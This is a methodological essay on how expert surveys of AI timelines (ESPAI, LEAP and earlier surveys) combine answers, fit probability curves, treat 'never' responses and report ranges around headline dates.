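Merging the two questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate and used the median, the 50% years were very close to the published ones. The raw answers also suggest that using the median instead of averaging changes the 50% year for HLMI only slightly. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answer was 20 years, and the averaged curve reached 50% after 17. In the fixed-years half, the median answer reached 50% at 40 years, and the averaged curve at 34.

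The 20% and 80% years are harder to separate, because Adamczewski shows the median results for each question only as plots. But the published numbers set limits. With equal weights, probability averaging would put the merged curve halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. In 2031, HLMI was at 20% and FAOL was lower, so the merged curve would still be below 20%. In 2047, HLMI was at 50%, which is enough on its own to lift the merged curve to at least 25%. The merged curve would therefore reach 20% between those years. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table:

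| Probability | HLMI alone, probability averaging | Merged, probability averaging (estimated) | Merged, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | between 2031 and 2047 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | about 2080 or somewhat earlier | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | between 2110 and 2843 | 2103 |

The median thus made the merged 20% date later and the merged 80% date earlier. Its effect at 80% must have been large, because under probability averaging the merged curve would have reached only 65% by 2110 and would have needed many more years to reach 80%. Merging made the 80% date much later and the median made it earlier again, so the overall change was only from 2110 to 2103.

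The 2042 date that Portfolio reports may rest on a different method from the 2047 date. Judging by the 2023 answers, though, a switch to the median would probably have left the date about the same or made it slightly later, so it is unlikely to explain the fall from 2047.

Adamczewski had doubts about the median but chose it because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. He considers averaging the probabilities reasonable too. The median's convenience is a weak reason for a change that moves the ends of the forecast so far.

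### Why the mean and median curves cross

For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the average curve and later rose above it, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%.

For early dates, most experts give a low probability and a minority give a high one. If three experts say 2%, 5% and 60%, the average is 22% but the median is only 5%. For dates decades later, most experts are nearly certain and a minority still have doubts. If the three say 40%, 95% and 99%, the average is 78% and the median is 95%. The minority can pull the average up for early dates and down for later ones, while the median stays close to the majority's view. The median curve is therefore steeper and looks more confident.

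FAOL shows this most clearly. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities, and a few optimists lift the average well above the median. By 2200 the median is higher than the average. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, but a sizable group of skeptics keeps the average far lower, so probability averaging does not bring FAOL to 80% until 2843. The year itself means little, because respondents gave dates or probabilities for the coming decades and the fitted curves extrapolate from those.

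The median's steeper curve leaves out the minority of optimists who expect FAOL by 2040. That is an improvement if they are careless forecasters, but it discards the survey's best information if they work closest to the newest systems.

### Why some methods fail on real answers

Arithmetic quantile averaging is simple for two experts but useless for ESPAI's data. In 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was 457,000 years. A few enormous answers, some meaning "never", dominate the means. Geometric averaging reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, and Adamczewski found that the median was the only method he could use to combine years.

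The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason: it is very sensitive to small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another lowers her answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the second expert has good grounds for being ten times more doubtful, but not if she just wrote down a very small number.

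A single answer of 0% sets the group's probability to 0% whatever the other experts say, because it corresponds to odds of zero and multiplying by zero gives zero. A single answer of 100% means infinite odds and sets the group's probability to 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. Both answers are common in ESPAI, for example 0% for FAOL within 10 years and 100% for retail salespeople by 2073.

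Fitted curves create the same problem even for people who avoided those answers, because far from the middle the curves get so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. Computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below one, so a probability of one in a billion billion stays above zero, but a probability equally close to 100% is rounded to exactly 100%.

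To handle answers of 0% or 100%, analysts can set a floor and a ceiling, which is known as winsorizing. But the result then depends on the limits they choose, and they can't tell from the answers which limits are right. If 30 of 100 experts answer 0% and the other 70 answer 20%, the ordinary average is 14%. The geometric mean of odds gives 8.7% if the analyst raises every zero to 1%, and 2.3% if she raises it to 0.01%.

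Adamczewski tried several limits for extreme probabilities on the HLMI and FAOL data. Averaging probabilities gave roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds when he moved all probabilities below about 10% or above about 90% to those limits. He considers these limits extreme, since half of the respondents had been asked specifically for the dates at which they would put the probability at 10% and 90%.

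### How two other surveys averaged

Two surveys of AI researchers used forms of the median before AI Impacts tried it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018, and 164 completed the questionnaire. They asked when AI could do given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do, either with many specialized ("narrow") systems or with a single broadly capable one. For a 50% chance, their results in years were:

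| Scenario | Median answer | Mean answer | Median of fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 | 65 | 25 |
| 90% of tasks, broad system | 32.5 | 61 | 33 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 50 | 78 | 50 |
| 99% of tasks, broad system | 50 | 106 | 56 |

Arithmetic quantile averaging would report the mean answer, which is between 1.6 and 2.6 times the median. The gap would probably have been far larger if Gruetzemacher and colleagues had not removed answers above 5,000 years, which they took to mean "never". In theory the two median columns should match, because the median curve reaches 50% at the median of the experts' 50% dates. They differ (50 against 56 years, for example) probably because the fitted curves do not pass exactly through people's answers.

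*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of combining the same answers. In 2019, the team asked 289 researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The team had planned to average the probabilities, as in 2016, but instead fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and drew the group's curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter.

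Zhang and colleagues gave several reasons for departing from the plan, including that the new method is less sensitive to outliers and that evidence from earlier work suggests it is more accurate. They also ran the planned analysis as a check. The new method produced a steeper curve, but its year for 50% probability, 2060, was close to the one from the planned method.

Taking the two medians separately is not the same as taking the median curve, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose three experts have gamma curves with these numbers:

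| Expert | Shape | Scale (years) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 28 years |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 35 years |
| 3 | 6 | 50 | 284 years |

The median shape is 6 and the median scale is 50, so the group's curve is the same as the third expert's and reaches 50% at 284 years. The ordinary median curve would reach 50% at 35 years. The example is contrived, and nothing like it happened at the 50% mark in 2019, but taking the median of the curves themselves avoids the risk.

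Changing the method also affects comparisons with earlier surveys, so Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to the 2016 ESPAI answers. This moved the HLMI date from the published 2061 to 2058. The 2019 forecast was 2060, two years later than the recalculated date but one year earlier than the published one. Neither difference is large enough to mean anything, and the two surveys defined the milestone differently, but a reader who compared the published dates would get the direction of the trend wrong.

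Newer surveys often report the median of the forecasters' medians instead of using curves. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an account of its yearly forecasting survey, that figure for HLMI is 2030. This is the date when the median curve would reach 50%, and the same is true of the median expert's date in LEAP. ESPAI's date of 2042 is calculated differently, but its 2023 answers suggest that changing the calculation would not close most of the 12-year gap. The definitions are a likelier cause, since AI Futures Project counts only cognitive tasks and ESPAI counts every task. The two surveys also asked different people at different times.

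## How does a long right tail change the headline date?

A long right tail can move a mean by centuries but barely affects a median, which ESPAI and LEAP use for their headline dates. It also limits what we can learn from a survey about late dates. Few questions cover them, so much of a published curve there comes from the formula that analysts fitted to the answers.

### Why date forecasts lean late

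Date forecasts skew right partly because a future milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive at any later date. Uncertainty about the speed of research stretches the late side further. If a milestone needs 100 units of work and the field is expected to complete five a year, the forecast wait is 20 years. At eight units a year, the wait would be 12.5 years, and at two it would be 50. Misjudging the speed by three units a year can therefore make the true date 7.5 years earlier or 30 years later than forecast.

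People may also have different kinds of reasons for the late part of a forecast. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The reasons for a later date include specific obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power from about 2028. For dates after 2045, the main reason is a leftover suspicion of being "fundamentally wrong about everything." The three dates don't show how much probability the writer sets aside for that suspicion.

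### One expert's tail and the group's tail

Skew can exist within one expert's forecast or across many experts' answers. If every expert were certain of a single date, and a few chose dates centuries away, the group's answers would be skewed although no individual forecast was. If all the experts gave the same lopsided probability curve, each forecast would be skewed but their median dates would be identical.

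Within one forecast, the mean is later than the median because doubling a wait adds more years than halving it removes. If an expert thinks that 12 and 48 years are equally likely, the middle date on a logarithmic scale is 24 years, but the mean is 30. For a lognormal forecast, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logged waiting time, the exact relation is

mean = median × exp(*σ*²/2).

With a median of 20 years, this gives:

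| *σ* | Mean | Year of 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 38 |
| 1 | 33 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 137 |
| 2 | 148 | 260 |

When an expert is fairly confident, her mean date is close to her median, but the mean rises quickly as she becomes less sure. At *σ* = 2, she gives the milestone an 84% chance of arriving before her mean date, so the mean is a poor guide to what she expects.

The same formula can describe the spread of answers across experts. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, experts gave a median of 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, with *σ* of about 0.95. A lognormal distribution with that median and *σ* would have a mean of about 31 years. The actual mean was 1,310 years, so ordinary disagreement explains very little of the gap between the median and the mean.

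A few enormous answers must explain the rest. None of them can have been a "never", because AI Impacts enters those as 100 million years, and one would have lifted the mean above 100,000 years. About 850 people answered, so their answers add up to about 1.1 million years. A single answer of a million years would supply most of that total, so the mean is almost no guide to what the other 849 or so people think.

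Answers given as probabilities cannot produce such a gap, because they stop at 100%. Limits on the possible answers matter for years too. In the 2012–13 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 170 people chose dates from a list that ran from 2012 to 5000, or ticked "never", which the analysts left out of the averages. HLMI had a looser definition there, covering most professions instead of every task. The combined results were:

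| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 14 years |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 41 years |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 108 years |

The mean date for a 50% chance is 41 years later than the median in the earlier survey and nearly 1,300 years later in ESPAI. The earlier survey's explanation is that outliers could only be late. ESPAI let respondents type in any number, while the earlier survey gave them a list of years ending at 5000, so the larger gap doesn't mean that ESPAI's respondents disagreed 30 times as much. If the list had ended at 2500, the mean would probably have been earlier, but the median would still have been 2040.

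Choosing the mean can also change which group looks more optimistic. In the same survey, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance, ten years earlier than the most-cited AI researchers. But the conference group's mean was 2073, one year later than the researchers' mean of 2072, because it had a few more extremely late answers, or later ones.

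### Fitting a curve to three answers

ESPAI's analysts need a full probability curve for each person to merge the survey's two question forms and to compare editions, because "within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey. Since 2016, they have fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers by least squares, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes.

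Two answers fix a gamma curve's shape and scale, and so determine its third date. If an expert answers 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points, the curve through the first two reaches 90% between years 52 and 53, which is close enough to the expert's answer of 50.

Suppose an expert answers 5, 10 and 150 years. She might expect current methods to work soon, but think that if they fail, the problem could take centuries. A gamma curve that rises from 10% at year 5 to 50% at year 10 leaves almost no probability beyond year 150, so it cannot match all three answers. The analyst's fitting software determines which answers the curve misses.

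The choice of fitted curve depends on the loss function, which measures how far a curve is from an expert's answers. ESPAI's analysts used squared error. If *p*ᵢ is the probability in an expert's answer and *q*ᵢ is the fitted curve's probability for the same year, the software minimizes the sum of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² over the three points. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds the same amount to the sum anywhere on the curve.

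The AI Impacts reanalysis includes one real respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years. The fitted curve raised this to 99.98%, which changed her odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1 and nearly eliminated the one-in-ten chance she had left for a longer wait. Measured by squared error, this change is no worse than turning 50% into 60%.

This was one of the worst fits. The median fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the poor fits that AI Impacts examined, the software tended to match two points closely and fit the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point.

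AI Impacts recommends log loss instead, which minimizes the sum of

−[*p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) ln(1 − *q*ᵢ)].

This rule heavily penalizes near-certainty that the expert did not express. Compared with a perfect match, turning 90% into 99.98% adds about 26 times as much penalty as turning 50% into 60%. When AI Impacts refitted the gamma curves with this rule, the end points were no longer ignored. The curves still missed some answers because they have only two adjustable numbers, whatever the loss function.

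Even a generalized gamma curve, which has three parameters, may not be able to match every possible set of three answers. Adamczewski concluded this from many attempts, though without a proof. He therefore used curves of his own design that pass smoothly through any number of points. Their exact method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves, so other researchers can check the ESPAI results.

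An exact fit is a clear improvement between the 10% and 90% dates because it keeps what the expert said. Beyond the 90% date it is still a guess, because infinitely many smooth curves pass through the same three points, with the last 10% of the probability falling anywhere from the following decade to the distant future.

### Why the combined forecast hardly moved

Together, these repairs barely changed the combined ESPAI forecast. Switching from squared error to log loss had almost no effect, and switching from gamma curves to exact ones had only slightly more. Other families, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, but writes that he does not fully understand why the effect was so small.

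Part of the answer may be that ESPAI averages probabilities. If a fitted curve turns one respondent's 90% into 99.98%, the odds change enormously, but the probability rises by only about ten percentage points, which moves the average of 1,000 respondents for that year by about 0.01 points. The errors also fall in different years for different people. One respondent's curve might fit badly at year 150 and another's at year 30, where it could miss in the other direction.

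These errors would matter more if the forecasts were combined using the geometric mean of odds. Suppose 100 experts all give 90% for the same year, and bad curve fits turn 15 of those answers into 99.98%. Averaging the probabilities gives 91.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 96%, so the bad fits alone would cut the group's remaining doubt from 10% to about 4%.

The respondent who gave 90% by year 150 left a 10% chance of a longer wait, which contributes at least 15 years to her mean (10% of 150 or more). Her fitted curve puts nearly all of that probability in earlier years. The average of everyone's mean dates would therefore depend heavily on the loss function.

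AI Impacts tested the effect on questions with hundreds of respondents. Its result may not hold for small subgroups, where one poorly fitted curve has more influence on the average. It also would not hold if most of the fits erred in the same direction at the same date, because averaging cannot remove a shared error.

### What three quartiles leave open

LEAP's 2026 forecast for AGI shows how far reasonable curves can diverge. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If we treat these as one person's forecast made in 2026, the waits are 13, 24 and 39 years. The upper half of this range spans 15 years, already wider than the lower half, which spans 11.

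Here are four curves fitted to those dates. The gamma curve has a shape of 2 and a scale of 14.3 years, and the lognormal has *σ* = 0.81. The beta curve has a fixed start in 2026 and a fixed end in 2100. The normal curve is symmetrical and bell-shaped.

| Curve | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Mean | Chance after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2025 | 2037 | 2050 | 2063 | 2075 | 2050 | 0.5% |
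| Beta | 2032 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2077 | 2053 | 0% |
| Gamma | 2034 | 2040 | 2050 | 2065 | 2082 | 2055 | 3.5% |
| Lognormal | 2034 | 2040 | 2050 | 2067 | 2094 | 2059 | 8% |

The normal curve is clearly wrong, because it puts about a tenth of its probability on dates before the survey. But it misses the quartiles by only two years, so a close match to the quartiles is weak evidence that a curve is right.

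The other three curves are all plausible, and they agree closely wherever the panel gave an answer. Their 10% dates are also within two years of each other, since there is little room between the survey and 2039. Later dates have no such limit. The 90% dates are 17 years apart, and the 99% date is 2121 for the gamma curve and 2184 for the lognormal. The means differ by six years, although all three curves have the same median.

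If AGI had not arrived by 2090, its chance of arriving in the following year would be about 6% and slowly rising under the gamma curve, but about 3% and falling under the lognormal. A falling chance would make sense if the long wait showed that the problem was unusually hard. LEAP's panelists may have views on how the chance would change after a long wait, but their three dates are not enough to infer them.

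The question's assumption favors the beta curve, because the panelists were not forecasting anything after 2100. For a question without a deadline, the quartiles alone would give no strong reason to prefer any of the three curves.

Murphy and colleagues fit a beta or gamma curve to LEAP answers when they need a full distribution. They choose a beta if the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, and a gamma if it has only one. They warn that results below the 25th and above the 75th percentile may be less reliable. Half of each forecast's probability lies in those regions. When a survey asks for 10% and 90% dates, as ESPAI does with half of its respondents, a fifth of the probability lies outside those dates.

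LEAP also measures the misfit in the units of the answer instead of in probability. For a date question, missing a distant date by ten years would then count as much as missing a near one by ten years. This helps prevent large errors on late dates, which a curve in ESPAI could miss by decades with little penalty because the fit used squared probabilities. But it can make the fit worse for early dates, where ten years matters more.

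Measures of spread are even more sensitive to the choice of curve than the mean is. In the example, the standard deviation is 20 years for the gamma curve and 32 for the lognormal, so the lognormal's variance is about 2.5 times as large. This affects LEAP's finding that experts' own uncertainty accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, because the calculation uses the variance of the fitted curves. The effect is probably smaller for LEAP than in the example, because many of its questions ask for percentages, which cannot have a tail beyond 100%.

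Medians and quartiles are safe to quote whichever reasonable curve the analysts fitted, as long as the survey asked about that part of the forecast. The mean, the 90% date from a survey that asked only for quartiles, and the chance of arrival after some distant year all depend on the curve as well as on the experts' answers. AI Impacts recommends publishing two dates, such as the dates by which arrival is 20% and 80% likely, instead of the median alone. For respondents who gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates, both fall within the range they were asked about.

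A median can fall outside the range of years a survey asks about, and ESPAI's date for the full automation of labor (FAOL) partly does. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% only after 93 years, but the fixed-years questions stopped at 50. If a respondent gave the median answers to those questions (2% at 20 years and 10% at 50), a gamma curve through both points would reach 50% after about 160 years, and a lognormal curve after about 230. Both dates depend on the choice of curve, because the respondent gave no forecast beyond 50 years.

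The combined FAOL date is less sensitive to the choice of curve than this example suggests. At year 93, the two curves put her probability at 26% and 22%, and the other half of the sample named their 50% dates directly. Changing the curve for everyone like her would move the combined probability by about two points and the date by perhaps several years. The 80% date for FAOL, 2843, is more sensitive to the choice of curve.

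## What should a survey do with experts who think it may never happen?

A survey should first ask how likely the milestone is to arrive at all, or by some distant year, and then ask when. Most surveys of AI milestones ask only for a date, so experts who doubt the milestone will happen have to find their own way of saying "never", and analysts have to decide how to treat those answers.

### Curves that stop short of 100%

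Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance that machines will never do every job, because some jobs prove impossible to automate or because civilization collapses first. Her cumulative curve climbs to 70% and stays there, so she has a 50% date but no 80% or 90% date. If *p* is her probability that the milestone ever arrives, and *G*(*t*) is her curve for when it arrives if it does, her full curve is

*F*(*t*) = *p* · *G*(*t*).

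ESPAI's gamma curves all rise to 100%, which amounts to setting *p* to 1 for everyone. Grace and colleagues fitted these curves even to answers of "never", which they replaced with 100 million years. The effect depends on which questions the expert answered with "never".

If an expert gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, no gamma curve comes close to all three answers. The best fit by squared error passes through the first two and misses the third by ten percentage points. It reaches 90% at about year 53, although she said her probability would never get that high. The method better preserves the view of a stronger skeptic, who gives 50 years for a 10% chance and "never" for 50% and 90%. Her best-fitting curve rises so slowly that it is still at about 15% after 1,000 years.

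Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they used for "never" made no difference to their analysis. But if an answer of 100 million years doesn't affect the curve, an answer of a billion wouldn't either, so the finding doesn't show that replacing "never" with a number preserves what people meant.

Skeptics who leave the answer boxes blank drop out of the average. If a tenth of the sample skipped the question because they gave the milestone no chance, the published 50% date would be the year by which the whole sample gave it an average chance of only 45%. Few people skip ESPAI's questions, so the effect there is probably small.

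Respondents who are given years and asked for probabilities can express "never" with low numbers, but those answers are ambiguous. In 2023, at least 15% of those asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL) in this form put its chance at 0% even after 50 years. Someone who expects FAOL in 60 years and someone who thinks it impossible would both answer 0% for all three years. Any gamma curve that starts late enough fits those answers almost perfectly, so the fitting software, not the respondent, determines the date.

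### How many people wrote "never"?

The means show roughly how many people in the other half of the sample wrote "never" about FAOL. AI Impacts lists means of 508,000 years for a 10% chance, 784,000 for 50% and 1.01 million for 90%, while the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. With about 387 people in this half, each "never" adds about 258,000 years to the mean. Two, three and four such answers would produce means of 517,000, 775,000 and 1.03 million years, close to the reported ones. About 1% of respondents therefore seem to account for nearly all of these means, though a few people may have typed enormous numbers instead of "never".

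That is too few people to explain the large cluster of fitted FAOL probabilities near 0% for 2080 and 2100. Most people in that cluster must have given distant dates or low probabilities, and their three answers don't show whether they expect FAOL in 2200 or doubt that it will ever come. The difference affects the late end of the forecast, because if respondents gave "never" an average probability of more than 20%, the group would have no 80% date. The gamma curves produce an 80% date anyway, which for FAOL was 2843.

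"Never" was much more common in surveys that offered it as an answer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom offered it in their 2012–13 survey, and the counts are on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI whose participants were one of the groups surveyed. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive, with "never" as one of four possible answers. Walsh (2017) reports Etzioni's results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

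| Survey | How people could answer "never" | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Tick a box | 1.2% for the 10% date, 4.1% for 50%, 16.5% for 90% |
| Etzioni | Choose it from four answers | 25% |
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Type it in place of a number | about 0.5% for the 90% date (estimated) |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | Type it in place of a number | about 1% for the 90% date (estimated) |

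The surveys also differ in their respondents, dates and milestones, so the box may not explain the whole difference. Showing it to a random half of a sample would isolate its effect.

Ticking "never" for the 90% date also means less than it seems to. It means only that the person gives the milestone at least a 10% chance of never arriving. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2, 7 and 28 of 170 people ticked "never" for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates respectively. If everyone answered consistently, 2 people gave "never" a probability of at least 90%, another 5 gave it between 50% and 90%, another 21 between 10% and 50%, and the rest no more than 10%. The group's average probability of "never" was therefore between 4% and 18%.

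Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians, which made their date for a 90% chance too early. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year for 90%, the published median of 2075 is the middle of those 142 answers. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. The date for a 50% chance would hardly change, because only seven people chose "never" there.

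A median can include "never" without turning it into a number, because a median depends only on the order of the answers. Walsh asked 301 AI and robotics experts the same question in 2017, with a list of years up to 2100 followed by "after 2100" and "never". The AI experts' median was 2061 for a 50% chance and 2109 for a 90% chance. Since 2109 is later than any year on the list, Walsh must have assigned a date to "after 2100", which the paper does not state. The answers show only that the median AI expert's 90% date was later than 2100.

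### Asking whether, then when

The Forecasting Research Institute split the AGI forecast in LEAP's eighth wave into two questions. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, assuming that it does.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Performance in 2025 is the standard, and running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different definition, which requires beating the top human performance on the "vast majority" of such tasks and does not mention cost.)

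The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that the milestone will happen. The median years, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on it happening, as are the experts' quartiles.

The year 2050 is therefore not when AGI becomes as likely as not. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The full forecast reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, and it reaches 75% when the conditional curve reaches 93.75%. The following dates come from the gamma curve fitted earlier to the panel's quartiles, with several values for the first answer:

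| Probability of arrival before 2100 | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2040 | 2050 | 2065 |
| 80% | 2042 | 2056 | 2090 |
| 60% | 2046 | 2072 | not reached |
| 40% | 2056 | not reached | not reached |

Restoring the missing 20% moves the median by six years and the 75% date by 25 years. The 75% date is also less certain. The beta curve, which ends in 2100, gives 2057 for the median and 2082 for the 75% date. The institute's summary has no quartiles for the superforecasters, but a gamma curve of the same shape would move their median from 2047 to 2052 or 2053.

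The 20% includes every year from 2101 onwards, so it is not the chance of "never" alone. A cut-off year makes the question clearer, but it groups experts who expect AGI in 2110 with those who think it is impossible.

A heading in the institute's summary omits the condition and gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", although the text below it explains the two steps correctly.

### Multiply first, then take the median

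No expert need have given both 80% and 2050, because each number is a separate median. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall probability is 24%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. The 2056 date calculated above has the same weakness. To avoid it, the institute would need to multiply each panelist's two answers to get a full curve for that person, then combine the curves.

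### Agreement about AGI is a different event

LEAP asked panelists to forecast what most of the panel will agree on, which can differ from whether AGI exists. The panel might not recognize AGI until some years after it appears, or might declare it too early. The panel would also have to still be running, and the institute has so far planned survey waves only through 2028.

If *p* is an expert's probability that the event happens, *a* is the chance that the panel confirms it when it has happened, and *b* is the chance that the panel confirms it when it has not, her answer should be

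*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*.

titotal, the critic who objected to LEAP's question about "rapid" progress, uses the example of someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If she expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time when that is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, she should answer 36%. For likely events, the panel's mistakes push the answer down instead. If the panel were wrong 10% of the time in either direction, an answer of 80% to the AGI question would imply a belief of 87.5%. Some of the missing 20% could therefore be doubt about the panel instead of doubt about AGI.

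The question about rapid progress was further from a plain forecast, because its 23% result was a predicted share of the panel, though the LEAP report first presented it as a probability. As titotal points out, a footnote described the figure in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning the election. Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. After titotal took up the argument, the institute corrected the report by December 2, 2025.

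New wording cannot fix answers from people who misunderstood the question. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and ended without a reminder of what respondents were supposed to answer. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the criticism was useful but had no large effect on the results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. That is a fair defense of the report, but the 23% is still hard to interpret.

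The institute asked about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the question gets useful information even from a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because he still has to predict what his colleagues will say. But titotal replied that one number cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has an even chance would answer 50%, and so would someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

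The AGI question is better designed in this respect because a majority either agrees or doesn't. The answer is therefore a real probability, which the institute can score if the panel survives. To separate the two views, titotal recommends also asking panelists directly what they believe, which for AGI means asking each for her own probability that such a system will exist before 2100.

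## What does the range around a headline date measure?

A range around a forecast can measure how precisely the survey estimated the experts' average, how far the experts disagree, how unsure a typical expert is, or disagreement and uncertainty combined. Charts show all four as similar bands or bars, so readers easily mistake one for another. For example, the sampling error in ESPAI's 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is two or three years at most, while the researchers' forecasts differ by decades.

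### Four ranges and how to compute them

**Sampling error** is how far the average might have moved if chance had brought in different respondents. ESPAI's analysts estimate it with the bootstrap. From 1,000 answers, a computer draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It averages the drawn answers, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. The interval's width is proportional to *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is the number of respondents, so having four times as many respondents halves the width, even if they disagree as much as before.

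**The spread of experts' medians** measures how much they disagree. Analysts sort the medians and report the ones a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. A larger sample makes these two values more reliable but does not bring them closer together. If half the field expects 2035 and the other half 2075, the two values will stay about 40 years apart however many researchers are surveyed.

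**The typical expert's own uncertainty** is estimated from the 25% and 75% values that each person gives. LEAP reports the median of all the 25% values and the median of all the 75% values. As the sample grows, each median settles down, but the two don't converge on each other. They can also come from different people. If three experts give ranges of 5–10, 10–50 and 30–35, the medians are 10 and 35. That range is 25 wide, even though two of the three experts gave ranges only 5 wide. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading it as an ordinary confidence interval, and they plan to summarize the width of each person's range in future work.

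**The pooled distribution** combines disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty. For LEAP, the analysts fit a curve to each expert's answers and mix the curves. In effect, a computer picks an expert at random, draws an outcome from her curve, and repeats this many times. The pooled interval is the middle half of these outcomes. Mixing the curves is the same as averaging the experts' probabilities, so disagreement widens the interval. More respondents make the ends of the interval more reliable but do not narrow it.

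### The four ranges on one question

LEAP asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median forecast was 18%. The question doesn't ask for a date, but it allows a comparison because Murphy and colleagues publish three of the four ranges for it side by side.

| Range | Share of work hours |
|---|---|
| Sampling error of the median, 95% interval (estimated) | about 16–20% |
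| Middle half of experts' medians | 9–30% |
| Median 25% value to median 75% value | 9–28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% |

The estimate in the top row is this report's own. It assumes that 300 experts answered and that the logarithms of their medians follow a bell curve. If the interval covered only the middle half, as the other three do, it would be about 17–19%.

The middle two ranges are nearly identical only by coincidence. If every expert had given a median of 18% and a range of 9–28%, the spread of medians would have been zero. Experts who were each certain of a different number would have disagreed a lot, with no individual uncertainty. Someone who sees only "9–30%" therefore cannot tell how unsure any of the experts is.

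The pooled interval is wider than either of these, but narrower than the two combined. Its top is 4.7 times its bottom, compared with 3.3 times for the medians and 3.1 times for the typical expert. The two spreads partly offset each other because an expert with a low median still allows for higher values, and one with a high median allows for lower ones. The pattern was the same when LEAP asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The experts' medians gave a range of 10–50%, the median quartiles 10–43%, and the pooled distribution 8.4–53.8%.

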